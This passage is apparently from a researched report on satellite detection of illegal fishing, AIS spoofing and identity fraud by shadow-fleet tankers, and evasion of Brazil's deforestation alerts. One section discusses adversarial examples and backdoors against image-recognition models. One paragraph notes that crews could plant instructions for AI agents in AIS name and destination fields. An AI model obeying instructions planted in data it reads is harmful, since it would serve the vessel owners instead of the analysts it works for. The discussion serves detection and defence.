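Neither study establishes why strictly protected areas have so little fishing. Crews may stay away because they expect a penalty, or because the gain *G* was small to begin with. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its management category did, and their university suggests that governments have met international targets by protecting areas where few boats fished. Raynor writes that her team can't tell the two explanations apart. Global Fishing Watch's *Message from the CEO* interprets the lack of fishing as a sign that enforcement is highly effective. It also offers better evidence for that view, which is that fishing almost completely stopped in two newly protected areas that Global Fishing Watch monitored in the Marshall Islands. The areas' location can't explain that change, but the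 boats may have moved elsewhere.

### What newer sensors and AI agents add

In July 2025 Global Fishing Watch added images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European optical satellites, to its free public map. Their pixels are 10 meters across, half as wide as Sentinel-1's, and users can check each detection by eye in a small picture. The organization reports that the new images nearly tripled the number of vessels it can detect. It also says it can now map 100 percent of the world's industrial fishing fleet, but darkness, cloud and the days between passes still leave gaps.

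The Planet images that Global Fishing Watch uses for smaller boats can show vessels down to about five meters. Its systems process around two million square kilometers of ocean a day and cover the world's coastal waters every one to three weeks. By early 2026 the organization had detected vessels more than 100 million times in Planet and Sentinel-2 images, though the same boat can appear many times. It had not yet sorted these detections by vessel type or produced the first global estimate of small-scale fishing from satellite images. In September Vargas Poulsen described the detector's raw output as noisy and said research partners would receive the small-boat dataset in a future release.

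That dataset could change which fleets are visible, since radar has mostly revealed industrial ones. *Assessing Loggerhead Turtle Exposure to Fisheries in Northwest Africa* notes that small-scale fleets in the region need not carry AIS and are missing from Global Fishing Watch's data, though they probably far outnumber industrial vessels. Global Fishing Watch plans to use the new detections first to check whether industrial ships stay out of zones reserved for small-scale fishers. That would help the small-scale fishers, who are the weaker party, but a government could also use the detections to police their boats.

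Global Fishing Watch's new *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* describes 11 warning signs of illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing in vessel tracks, with records of AIS gaps from 2017 to 2025. Several count meetings at sea, where boats may transfer catch, including meetings with ships that regional fisheries bodies have blacklisted or that have been reported for forced labor. Two measure how many such meetings separate a vessel from a known offender. The rest cover the length and number of voyages, gaps in AIS, and hours when two vessels broadcast the same identity.

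The indicators measure behavior, and their link to illegal fishing comes from a literature review and expert judgment. Legal distant-water boats also make long voyages, and a law-abiding captain may once have met a blacklisted ship. Because the indicators come mainly from AIS, they reveal little about boats that never broadcast. The dataset also classifies vessels by type using a proof-of-concept model, so its results could differ from those on the public map, which Global Fishing Watch planned to update with the new model in October 2026.

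Ai2's Skylight platform is aimed more directly at enforcement. Since March 2026, its near-real-time detections of boat lights at night have also appeared on Global Fishing Watch's map. Skylight's satellite detection models are open source, but its public map deliberately omits some of the full platform's content.

On 23 September 2026 Global Fishing Watch and Ai2 announced that they would move from sharing data to building tools together. Skylight's *Ai2 and Global Fishing Watch unite to bring AI agents* describes plans for joint image-recognition models, a single system for processing detections, and agents that answer analysts' questions, as Ai2's Shippy does. The night-light detections and Shippy already work, but the joint models and agents were still plans when they were announced. Global Fishing Watch calls its own earlier agent trials highly experimental. Whether such agents help deterrence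 depends on how many offenders they miss and how many honest crews they flag.

### Limits of vessel detection

| Source | Smallest boats | Time between images | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 radar | Most over 25 m, few under 15 m | About 6 days with two satellites | First kilometer from shore, most of the open ocean |
| Sentinel-2 optical | Smaller than radar can show | About 5 days | Cloud and darkness |
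| Planet optical | About 5 m | One to three weeks | Cloud, darkness, waters far from shore |
| Night lights | Depends on the boat's lights | One night | Boats without bright lights |

Size is only one reason radar can miss a small boat. Wood and fiberglass reflect radar weakly, and echoes from a rough sea can hide a small hull. A boat side-on to the radar shows up better than one pointing toward it. Two boats of the same length can therefore have quite different chances of being detected on the same night.

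Even large ships can go undetected between satellite passes. Suppose a trawler spends 12 hours in a reserve, a radar satellite passes once every six days at a random time, and the software finds 80 percent of vessels of that size. The chance of detecting the trawler is 0.5/6 × 0.8, or about 7 percent. Over 20 such trips, the chance of at least one detection rises to about 75 percent. Radar is therefore much better at finding areas that poachers visit regularly than at catching a single raid.

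But the satellites don't pass at random times. ZME Science notes that the radar images usually date from early morning and evening, so a crew that enters a reserve after the evening pass and leaves before the morning one will never appear in them. Raynor and colleagues' density estimate covers only the hours when the satellites passed. It would be too low if poachers worked mainly in the middle of the night, and better software could not find the boats missing from the images.

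Coverage is thinnest near shore and far out at sea. Paolo and colleagues left out the first kilometer from shore because rocks and uncertain coastlines confuse the software, and much of the traffic there is small craft. On the open ocean, watchers depend mostly on AIS, so they see distant-water fleets best when crews leave it on. More satellites could narrow this gap, though a dedicated constellation would be expensive.

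If a radar detection matches no AIS signal, the watcher can't tell whether it and a detection in the next image, six days later, are the same ship. Identifying the ship requires an AIS broadcast from before or after the image, a sharper photograph, or a patrol close enough to read the hull.

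## How do ships hide, and how are they found out?

Most concealment at sea involves tampering with AIS, because radar doesn't give a ship's name. A crew can switch the transponder off, broadcast a false position, or broadcast an identity that belongs to another ship or to no ship at all. These methods have different drawbacks for the ship, and different checks expose them.

### Going dark

Switching off a transponder takes no equipment or skill. It raises the risk of collision, because other ships lose one way of locating the vessel. It also leaves a gap in the ship's track that anyone following it can see, but gaps also occur for innocent reasons, such as poor reception in crowded waters or the handover from shore antennas to satellites.

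Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to separate deliberate gaps in AIS transmissions from technical ones, using 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They discarded gaps that were shorter than 12 hours, within 50 nautical miles of shore, or in areas where satellites receive AIS poorly. They counted a remaining gap as deliberate only if satellites had picked up the ship often in the 12 hours before it. On a test set of labeled cases, 86 percent of the gaps that the rule classified as deliberate were in fact deliberate.

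The rule flagged 55,368 suspected cases. If it was as accurate on the full data as in the test, about 7,700 were false alarms. More than 40 percent of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one suspected case. The gaps hid between 3 and 6 percent of the vessels' time at sea, depending on how one counts gaps longer than two weeks.

Welch and colleagues then trained a model to compare the places where vessels went dark with the places where they fished with AIS on. The best predictor of going dark was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships, which take catch from fishing boats at sea and can mix illegal fish with legal fish. Vessels went dark most often about 200 nautical miles from shore, where most exclusive economic zones end. The share of these cases in or beside zones claimed by two states was twice the share of fishing activity there. One trawler, the Oyang 77, switched off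 its AIS nine times beside Argentina's zone before the Argentine coast guard arrested it for fishing illegally inside the zone.

Other patterns suggest legal motives. Tuna purse seiners, which encircle schools of fish with a net, tended to go dark near reported pirate attacks off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. For trawlers, the best predictor of going dark was chlorophyll, a sign of productive water, so their crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from rivals. A cluster off Alaska consisted of American trawlers that competitors could no longer see but US authorities could still track through VMS.

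It is hard to check whether piracy explains a gap in a ship's AIS signal. The head of a European firm whose ships collect fish at sea blames pirates for its AIS gaps off West Africa, according to an article on the website of FCWC, a regional fisheries committee. Patrols are scarce in those waters, which helps both pirates and poachers, so a single gap could mean that a ship was avoiding pirates or hiding illegal fishing.

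Repeated gaps are more informative. Criminologists at Florida International University and Georgia Southern University studied more than 3,600 dark journeys off 23 West African countries over three years. Adkins (2026), in *Now you see them*, reports that 11 ships accounted for 73 percent of them. The percentage may refer to all 3,600 journeys or only to the 1,058 by vessels under flags of convenience, which are registrations in countries with weak oversight. Each of the 11 ships would have gone dark about every five days on average in the first case and every 16 days in the second, which is more plausible because their absences sometimes lasted weeks.

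Vessels under flags of convenience averaged about five times as many dark journeys as the others, and nearly half of their journeys began or ended beyond the boundary of an exclusive economic zone. Neither going dark nor flying a flag of convenience proves illegal fishing. But the criminologist Stephen Pires argues that authorities need not chase every dark vessel if they can board the 11 worst and ask for their documents. In the inspection game, a poor coastal state could cheaply raise the inspection rate *q* to nearly 100 percent for the ships that go dark most. The list stops being useful if those ships change their names and numbers.

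### False positions

A ship that broadcasts a false track avoids the gap in its record that going silent would leave. In Nautilus' *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide* (2024), the economist Jennifer Raynor says that missing data might be easier to deal with than bad data, because subtle falsification can disappear among millions of genuine signals. But watchers can disprove a false position without knowing where the ship really is, by finding empty water at the position it broadcasts.

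Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who works with Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, a non-profit that uses satellite images to study environmental harm, uses three main tests to find false AIS positions. First, he examines the shape of the track. Real ships drift at anchor and vary their speed, while software often produces identical loops, sudden jumps or an anchored position that never moves. Second, he compares the reported position with the location of the receiver that picked up the signal. A satellite can pick up AIS from about 1,500 nautical miles away, and 99 percent of the messages that shore antennas receive come from within 50, so a position far outside the receiver's range must be false. Third, he checks whether radar shows a hull at the reported position.

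All three tests apply to the Kapitan Schemilkin, the first Russian-flagged tanker caught broadcasting false coordinates. Bergman (2022) calculated that the 138-meter ship should have appeared in 36 Sentinel-1 radar images between January and August 2022, but it appeared in only 28. Seven of the eight absences fell between 6 June and 12 July, while ships of similar size nearby showed up normally. Radar detects a tanker this long more than 95 percent of the time. If misses are independent, the chance of radar missing a ship that was there in all seven images is less than one in a billion.

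The track showed the tanker circling slowly in Greek waters. Whoever made it had varied the speed and kept the circles from repeating exactly, but the positions of the satellites that received the signal placed the ship farther west. Bergman searched radar images for ships of similar length with no AIS match and found 17. In a sharper photograph, one near Malta resembled the tanker. The crew had also kept the destination field accurate, entering first Malta and later a power plant in Northern Cyprus, where photographs again showed a matching ship. Bergman suggests that different crew members may have handled the false track and the destination field without talking to each other.

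In early 2023, four tankers about 180 meters long broadcast positions off Bulgaria and Romania, but SkyTruth (2023) found that antennas some 400 miles away, on the Russian side of the Black Sea, were receiving signals from three of them. That narrowed the search for those three to a few docks and anchorages. The fourth, the Katsuyama, broadcast false positions for over a month. Its real location stayed unknown, possibly because the antenna in the Kerch Strait had stopped working.

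Fishing vessels have mostly used cruder methods. Global Fishing Watch's *When Vessels Report False Locations* describes a Chinese vessel that seemed to sail across Antarctica. Its broadcast coordinates differed from the real ones by a fixed amount, and once analysts had worked out that amount, they could recover its true track, from the squid grounds off Argentina to a port in Peru. They saw the same kind of shift in 30 vessels, and estimated at the time that fewer than one fishing vessel in 1,000 consistently shifted or flipped its position. The impossible longitude of the longliner that Tuvalu arrested in 2026 suggests that crude falsification still happens.

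### Telling a lying crew from a jammed receiver

A ship may also broadcast a false position because someone else's signals have misled its satellite-navigation receiver. Armed forces transmit false navigation signals to confuse drones and missiles, and every receiver in range can report the wrong place as a result. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for this in AIS data. It first flags ships that appear to move impossibly far or fast between two messages. It then keeps a case only if at least two ships jumped from within about 10 kilometers of each other to within about 10 meters of the same point.

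Between mid-December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the tool repeatedly found such jumps in the Baltic and Black Seas, near Murmansk and in the harbor of Haifa. In several places, different ships appeared to travel around the same perfectly smooth circle. Because the tool discards single ships, it cannot catch one crew that falsifies its own position, but it can support a crew's innocent explanation. It also makes mistakes, most visibly around Amsterdam, where faulty data produced apparent jumps every day. Winkel and colleagues stress that AIS data alone can't establish who caused a jump.

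The tanker Skipper, which the US Coast Guard boarded in December 2025, had both kinds of error in its reported position within hours. On 5 July the position jumped into circles at an Iranian oil terminal for 33 minutes, which SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) attributes to outside interference. That evening or overnight the position began to follow an unrealistic track, and a radar image from the next morning showed no ship there, although the Skipper is 333 meters long. A tracking company placed the ship at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal on 8 July. From 27 October to 8 December its reported position drifted off Guyana, but a photograph from 18 November showed the ship loading at a terminal in Venezuela.

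Even a fabricated track doesn't prove that the ship's crew made it. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* found simulated positions for a number of ships, including warships. Digital signatures on AIS messages would make it much harder to impersonate a ship, but Bergman told Nautilus that replacing equipment on about 200,000 ships would take a very long time. A signature would confirm only which transmitter sent a message, so an owner could still send a false position with a valid signature.

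### How far falsification has spread among tankers

Oil sanctions give tanker owners a strong reason to falsify AIS data, and by 2026 some of them were doing it in groups. An investigation by the shipping-data company Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea using identical devices to send false coordinates, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026). All the false positions froze at 08:13 UTC, and six of the ships transmitted two positions at once. One of them, the Pirop, appeared on 27 August in two places about 800 kilometers apart, as FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026) also reports.

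False position reports have followed the trade routes. In early 2025 seven tankers broadcast fake positions in the Sea of Japan for several days and then turned back, often reporting a new draught (how deep the hull sits in the water), which Infomarine takes as a sign that they had loaded oil. RUSI's *The imitation game* (2026) cites a researcher who told The i Paper that after Russian tankers began avoiding the English Channel, AIS manipulation increased along their new route north of Scotland and west of Ireland.

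Navies also fake ship positions. In May 2026 the Russian tanker General Skobelev, part of a naval convoy, disappeared from AIS for two days and then reappeared off Estonia, while satellite images showed the convoy between Italy and Malta, according to ItaMilRadar's *Russian convoy operating south of Sicily (spoofs AIS near Estonia)* (2026).

No one has published a reliable count of all the cases in which ships hide. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports a significant rise in spoofing incidents during 2025, but the company sells tracking services, and better detection would also raise the number of incidents detected.

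### False and borrowed identities

A ship's Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), the radio number that AIS broadcasts, changes whenever the ship changes flag. Its International Maritime Organization (IMO) number stays with the hull from construction to scrapping. In *Flags of Deceit*, Brunila (2026) examined 807 sanctioned ships in Russia's shadow fleet, the aging tankers that carry oil in breach of Western sanctions, and found that the median ship had already sailed under three earlier flags. Changing flag is legal, and watchers can still follow the ship by its IMO number.

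Some owners disguise a ship with the IMO number of one that has been scrapped. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) counted 46 scrapped tankers whose numbers were in active use, up from 19 a year earlier. An IMO number ends in a check digit calculated from the other six, which exposes many invented numbers. A stolen number passes this check because it is genuine, so watchers need records of which ships have been scrapped.

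Lloyd's List also traced a tanker called Macho Queen, which stopped broadcasting its own IMO number and reappeared five weeks later as Lavin. It was now using the IMO number of a tanker scrapped in 2018 and an MMSI from Mali, which has no coast. It then switched to an MMSI from Comoros that another tanker had started using two days earlier. Anyone with the right databases could have spotted the scrapped ship, the landlocked flag and the duplicate number, but only by comparing all three sources.

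Two ships can also exchange identities. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes what trackers call a handshake, in which a tanker meets a fishing boat and each then broadcasts as the other. Looking for broadcast positions with no ship there won't expose the swap, because a real ship is transmitting from each one. But each ship is the wrong size for its claimed identity. Radar length estimates that are off by 20 meters can still easily distinguish a trawler from a 180-meter tanker, though not one trawler from another.

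The main risk of a false identity is legal. A ship that falsely flies a flag may count as stateless, and any country's navy may board a stateless ship. In June 2026 Britain seized the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel and set out to prove that its Cameroonian flag was false. Over the next two months no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil, according to the tracking company Windward, cited in FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026). More than 80 ships moved to the real Russian flag between July and September. The seizure seems to have deterred false flags, but the oil kept moving on ships with a state's protection.

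Ships elsewhere kept using false flags after Russia's switch. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) reports that the data company Kpler classed 354 ships as at risk of using false flags in October 2026, up from 157 in November 2025. Windward counted 278 Iranian-linked ships with fake identities between early August and early November. The ships were 26 years old on average, and an owner risks less money by sending an old ship than a new one. Some of the harm falls on poorer states. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the IMO found that more than half of reported false-flag cases involve African flags.

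### Fooling the software that reads the images

A ship could try to deceive image-recognition software instead of changing its own broadcasts. An adversarial example is an input designed to mislead a machine-learning model, such as a printed pattern that makes a detector miss an object a person would see at once. A related attack, called a backdoor, corrupts the training data so that the model fails when its input contains a particular trigger.

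*The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) treats methods of fooling neural networks as a threat to AI analysis of satellite images. That concern rests on experiments with patterned camouflage against aerial detectors, physical objects used to attack a detector for aerial images, and backdoors in networks trained on satellite images. The researchers usually chose the model they attacked. None of the concealment cases above depended on fooling a neural network, and the evidence that anyone has done so at sea is weak.

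Adversarial patterns painted on a ship are unlikely to hide it from satellite radar. A trawler covers only a pixel or two in a Sentinel-1 image, too few to show a pattern, and paint that confuses a camera doesn't change a radar echo. Radar detection also first picks out ships with a brightness threshold, not a neural network, so adversarial patterns wouldn't work at that step. The sharp images that analysts use to recognize individual hulls are a more plausible target. Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear* reports that TankerTrackers.com has built a visual search engine from photographs of thousands of tankers. An owner might defeat it by repainting the ship, without knowing any machine learning.

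AI agents may give ships a newer way to hide. The crew fills in some fields of AIS messages, such as the ship's name and destination, and could use them to give instructions to an agent that reads them. Developers can limit this risk by having the agent treat these fields only as data.

### Is it expensive to deceive every sensor?

Watchers often argue that a ship can deceive one sensor much more easily than all of them. Raynor compares the sensors to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. How well this layering works depends on how long the ship has to keep up the deception. Suppose a large tanker broadcasts a false position in waters that a radar satellite images every six days, and the software detects 95 percent of ships that size. If the tanker does this for 12 hours, the chance that a satellite pass exposes it is about 8 percent. The chance rises to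 about 48 percent after three days and to 99.75 percent after 12 days, when the satellite has passed twice.

A ship that broadcasts a false position near a coast for a long time is very likely to be caught, provided someone compares the data. A brief deception usually goes undetected, and the radar check is of little use on the open ocean because Sentinel-1 rarely images it. A ship's false data must also be consistent. Investigators could spot the Kapitan Schemilkin from its destination field and the tankers in the Sea of Japan from their draught. To pass every check, a crew would need a second ship in the right place, a believable track, consistent paperwork and a port willing to keep quiet.

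Two tankers can use different methods to hide an oil transfer between them. Maritime Optima's *Russian Spoofing in the Gulf of Oman has Become More Advanced* reports that the Prisma, in the Gulf of Oman, broadcast a false position off Duqm while it was transferring oil to or from the Rozmarine, which had switched off its AIS. On AIS, the Prisma's track looked innocent and the Rozmarine's had a gap. A radar image of the claimed position would have shown that the Prisma was not there, but only if a satellite had passed over during the transfer.

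Finding hidden ships takes effort too. In an article about gas carriers in the Russian Arctic, gCaptain notes that analysts must compare each ship's AIS position with satellite images, that cloud can block the view for days, and that most of the ships are doing nothing wrong. SkyTruth automatically compares AIS with radar and flags ships over 80 meters that repeatedly fail to appear, which removes much of this work for large vessels. This is the clearest case in which automation has reduced the effort of finding ships faster than the effort of hiding them. The comparison works much less well for fishing boats under 25 meters, which radar often misses.

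Some deceptions work even if they are later exposed. The frozen positions in the Black Sea were partly meant to protect tankers from Ukrainian attack, and many of the ships also carried nets and metal frames against drones. A false position that confuses an attacker for a few hours can protect a ship even if analysts expose it the following week. The Skipper's second false track lasted six weeks, long enough to hide a loading in Venezuela. A poacher in a marine reserve likewise needs to stay unseen only until the catch is aboard.

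### Who can afford to hide

The smallest boats are already hard to see, so they gain little from more elaborate ways of hiding. An industrial fishing vessel can hide just as easily by no longer broadcasting its position, but it has more to lose if caught. Pires suggests confiscating vessels or withdrawing their insurance, without which many ports would refuse them.

Tanker owners can spend heavily on hiding because their cargo is so valuable. The Skipper could carry at least 1.1 million barrels, so a full cargo would be worth at least $66 million at an illustrative price of $60 a barrel. A second transponder, a new name and several changes of flag cost almost nothing next to that, and an owner who expects an old ship to make only a few more voyages may accept its loss. States face the fewest constraints, because a navy that broadcasts a false position faces no license inspector, and its government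 can give a genuine flag to the tankers it depends on. Better cross-checking therefore puts the most pressure on private operators of mid-sized and large ships who still need licenses, insurers and ports.

Owners can also hide their identities through legal arrangements that satellites can't detect. A flag shows where a fishing vessel is registered, but not who owns it or profits from it (Oceana 2026). A company's vessel can broadcast its true position on AIS all season under a legal flag, and the coastal state may still be unable to name the person responsible.

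## Do satellite alerts stop illegal forest clearing or only change its form?

People who clear forest illegally can't hide it by falsifying a signal, as ships can. But they can clear patches too small for the satellites to detect, cut kinds of forest that the official maps leave out, or thin a forest without removing it. Brazil offers the best evidence on how often this happens, because it monitors the Amazon with two satellite systems that have different blind spots, and researchers have compared the results with other satellite data.

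### How DETER and PRODES work

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has used PRODES to map each year's loss of old-growth forest since 1988, according to *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023). The images are taken in the dry season, when there is least cloud, and have pixels 20 to 30 meters across. PRODES records only complete or nearly complete removal of the trees. INPE never reclassifies a place it has marked as cleared, so PRODES doesn't record the cutting of forest that has grown back.

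INPE maps clearings larger than one hectare but publishes only those over 6.25 hectares, to keep the figures comparable over time. *Identification of Deforestation Areas in the Amazon Rainforest Using Change Detection Models* (2025) notes that this can delay when a clearing is counted. If a landholder clears four hectares one year and three adjoining hectares the next, all seven appear in the second year's figures.

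INPE launched DETER, an alert system that guides enforcement, in 2004 as part of a government plan against deforestation. Its satellite sensor photographed the whole Brazilian Amazon every day. The alerts went to Ibama, the federal environmental police, every two weeks at first and every weekday from 2011. Daily coverage meant using coarse images. Each pixel was 250 meters across and covered 6.25 hectares, and DETER could detect only clearings larger than 25 hectares, the area of four pixels.

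Speed matters because Brazilian officers can seize or destroy a tractor only if they arrive before the crew has finished and taken it away. Losing a tractor costs the offender much more than the usual punishment, a fine, because the government collects few of the fines it issues in the Amazon. Before 2004, Ibama relied on its own intelligence and anonymous calls to a hotline, and officers often arrived too late. In the deterrence condition, DETER raised the chance of detection *d* and, by getting officers there in time, the penalty *F*.

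### What clouds show about enforcement

Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from 27,772 square kilometers in 2004 to 4,571 in 2012, according to *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues, 2018). DETER satellite alerts may not explain the drop, because over the same years the government created large protected areas and restricted farm credit, crop prices changed, and soy traders agreed to stop buying from newly cleared land. Comparing municipalities doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement either, because officers go where clearing is heaviest. In the data of Assunção and colleagues, the simple correlation between fines and clearing in the following year was almost exactly zero, which would make enforcement look ineffective.

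They got around this with clouds. Cloud blocked DETER's view, so a cloudy year brought a municipality fewer alerts and fewer visits from officers, for reasons unrelated to how much its landholders wanted to clear. Economists call such a source of accidental variation an instrument. The calculation has two steps:

fines this year = *β* × cloud cover this year + controls

clearing next year = *δ* × fines predicted from cloud cover + controls

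The second step uses only the variation in enforcement that cloud cover explains, so it leaves out enforcement by officers who came because clearing was already heavy. The data cover 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. The analysis compares each municipality with itself in other years and controls for rainfall, temperature, crop prices and cloud cover in the PRODES images. Fines are a proxy for the presence of officers, because officers issue one for nearly every offense they find.

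An increase of 10 percentage points in cloud cover reduced the number of fines by 5.6 percent. In the second step, a 50 percent increase in monitoring and enforcement reduced clearing the next year by an estimated 25 percent. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 48 percent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The method fails if clouds affect clearing in some other way, such as by making the ground too wet for tractors. Assunção and colleagues tested for this with NASA cloud data that go back to before DETER. From 2006 onward, a cloudy year led to more clearing the next year. Before DETER, it mostly made no difference, and the one exception, in 2002, went the other way. Cloud cover also didn't predict clearing in earlier years. These checks make it hard to explain the result by weather alone.

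Their simulation of a world without DETER deserves less weight. They calculate that if fines had stayed at their level before DETER, landholders would have cleared 279,000 square kilometers between 2007 and 2016, compared with the 69,500 that PRODES recorded. That total equals about ten years of clearing at the 2004 peak, which would have required demand for land to stay at its height for the whole decade.

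The study can't show why enforcement worked. It may have deterred landholders by leading them to expect punishment, or it may have deprived them of the machines they needed to go on clearing. Some of the clearing may also have moved elsewhere. The abstract of a 2019 draft stated that displacement into neighboring areas did not drive the results, but the published abstract omits this.

A larger problem is that the study measures clearing with PRODES, whose published figures leave out small patches. If officers frightened landholders into cutting patches of five hectares instead of fifty, the figures would show less clearing, and the study would count the evasion as a success.

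*DETERring more than Deforestation* (Araujo, Possebom and Setti, 2025) later applied the same cloud method to death records, which landholders cannot distort by cutting smaller patches. It estimated that DETER prevented about 1,477 homicides a year, or 15 percent. Much of the violence in the region comes from disputes over land, so the result suggests that enforcement changed more than the shape of clearings. The evidence is indirect, however, because officers may discourage violence just by being nearby. Any flaw in the cloud method would also affect both studies, and the homicide count includes deaths from self-harm and deaths of undetermined intent, to make up for poor records.

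### Alerts outside Brazil

DETER sends its alerts to a police force with the power to act on them. In 2021, the economist Fanny Moffette and colleagues studied what happens when alerts are available to anyone. They compared forest loss in 22 tropical countries from 2011 to 2018, before and after the University of Maryland launched a free alert system called GLAD in 2016. GLAD has a resolution of about 30 meters and can issue alerts every eight days if the sky is clear. Users subscribe through Global Forest Watch, a mapping platform that became Global Nature Watch in 2026, and receive weekly emails with the coordinates of new losses in an area they choose.

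Making the alerts available did not measurably change forest loss in any region. In Africa, however, the probability of loss fell by 18 percent relative to the 2011–2016 average in areas where somebody had subscribed to them. The University of Maryland estimates that this avoided about 495 square kilometers of loss a year. The reduction was larger in protected areas and concessions, where someone already had the authority or a duty to act.

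Subscriptions to GLAD alerts had no robust effect in South America or Asia. In Grow's *A View from Space Can Save the Trees* (2021), Moffette offers two after-the-fact explanations. People in countries such as Indonesia and Peru were already using other monitoring systems, so GLAD added less there, and political unrest disrupted Colombia and Venezuela, which made up a large part of the sample. But in a separate trial in Peru, forest loss was lower where Indigenous communities received alerts and training to act on them.

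The African result has a weakness that the cloud study avoids. Organizations chose whether to subscribe, and one that signs up for weekly alerts about a park has probably just decided to protect it, perhaps with new money and more rangers. Moffette's team excluded subscriptions by academics and by staff of the World Resources Institute, which helped fund the research, but that doesn't separate the effect of the emails from the effect of the decision to protect the park.

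### Smaller clearings

In 2002, clearings under 25 hectares, too small for the DETER satellite system to detect, made up less than a quarter of the forest area cleared in the Brazilian Amazon. By the early 2010s they made up more than half, according to Assunção, Gandour and colleagues (2015) in *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size*. The timing is consistent with landholders learning DETER's limit and staying below it.

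But a rising share of small clearings doesn't prove that anyone switched to them, because their share also rises if large clearings become rare and small ones continue as before. Climate Policy Initiative's *Strengthening Brazil's Forest Protection in a Changing Landscape* reports that the total area of clearings under 25 hectares stayed constant over these years. That can't be exactly right if the starting point is the 2004 peak, because total clearing fell by almost 80 percent while the small clearings' share rose from a quarter to half, so their area must have shrunk. Montibeller, Kmoch and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing fragmentation of forest cover in Brazil's Legal Amazon*, used a different dataset and found that the area of patches under 6.25 hectares held steady from 2001 to 2015 while large patches declined.

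Large landholders may have evaded the alerts by making small clearings even though the total area of small clearings held steady, since that total might otherwise have fallen. But the steady total rules out the possibility that they cleared as much as before in smaller pieces. Smaller pieces are also less practical. Someone who wants 1,000 hectares of pasture and never clears 25 in one piece needs more than 40 patches separated by standing forest, which are harder to fence and graze than one large field.

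### Loss that PRODES does not count

In 2008, the government began using PRODES to punish clearing. Counties with high PRODES figures faced limits on credit, and officials matched the maps with property records to find the owners of newly cleared land. In *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?*, Richards, Arima and colleagues (2016) asked whether landowners then moved their clearing to places and patch sizes that PRODES leaves out.

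Richards and colleagues compared PRODES with Global Forest Change, a worldwide dataset that records any loss of tree cover, including small patches, regrown forest and dry forest. Nobody used Global Forest Change to punish landowners, so few had a reason to avoid it. From 2002 to 2008 the two datasets gave similar annual averages, about 19,000 square kilometers in PRODES and 20,000 in Global Forest Change. From 2009 to 2013 the averages were about 5,000 in PRODES and near 10,000 in Global Forest Change. After dividing the region into 4,931 squares, the researchers estimated that PRODES fell nearly 9,000 square kilometers further after 2008 than it would have if it had followed the other dataset, a difference about the size of Puerto Rico.

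Even if all of this was evasion, it offset only a small part of the decline. At the 2002–2008 pace, PRODES would have recorded about 95,000 square kilometers of clearing over the next five years, but it recorded about 26,000. The missing 9,000 square kilometers equal about 13 percent of the difference.

The estimate may also be too high, because the two sources could have drifted apart even if people hadn't changed how they cleared forest. Global Forest Change picked up only about 73 percent of the loss that PRODES reported, and it included other losses that PRODES doesn't count. Suppose that percentage stayed constant and the other losses were always 6,500 square kilometers a year. Global Forest Change would then have shown about 20,400 square kilometers when PRODES showed 19,000, and about 10,200 when PRODES showed 5,000. These figures almost match the averages that Richards and colleagues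 report. The 6,500 figure is realistic, since they put the loss in patches under 6.25 hectares alone at 5,000 to 6,000 square kilometers a year. Their rounded figures also show that a gap of several thousand square kilometers had already opened in 2006 and 2007, before anyone used PRODES for punishment.

Fire also complicates the comparison. Global Forest Change counts some burned forest as lost, and its totals jumped in 2010 and 2012, when satellites also recorded many more fires. Kalamandeen and colleagues restricted both sources to the forest that PRODES monitors and still found that they diverged over time. Patches under 6.25 hectares rose from about 23 percent of the loss there in 2004 to about 53 percent in 2013. But they warn that fire damage may inflate the number of small patches. They also found the same pattern in Bolivia, where monitoring and penalties are weaker. If landholders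 were cutting smaller patches where they faced little risk of punishment, evasion can't be the whole explanation in Brazil.

### Evaders or smallholders?

The rival explanation is that large landowners stopped clearing while poor farmers, who had always cleared small plots, carried on. Records of who owns the cleared land could help distinguish the two explanations. If large landowners were evading DETER by clearing smaller patches, their share of all clearing should have stayed the same, whereas if they stopped and smallholders carried on, the smallholders' share should have grown.

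*Deforestation Scale and Farm Size* tests this by overlaying the PRODES maps on the boundaries of about 71,000 registered properties in Mato Grosso and Pará, which together accounted for about two-thirds of the forest cleared in most of the years studied. The results differed.

| | Mato Grosso | Pará |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clearing on large properties | About 70% throughout | 60% in 2002, about 40% in 2012 |
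| Share of clearing on small properties | Under 10% throughout | 15% in 2002, about 40% in 2012 |
| Smallholders' clearing in patches under 25 ha, 2002 | Under 25% | Over 60% |
| Fall in clearing on small properties, 2002–2012 | Over 90% | 69% |
| Fall in clearing on medium and large properties, 2002–2012 | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Mato Grosso fits the evasion account because large properties kept doing most of the clearing, but in smaller patches. In Pará, most smallholders were clearing patches too small for DETER to detect before the system existed, and enforcement affected them less than it affected their larger neighbors. Larger landowners in Pará also moved to small patches, so both explanations probably apply there.

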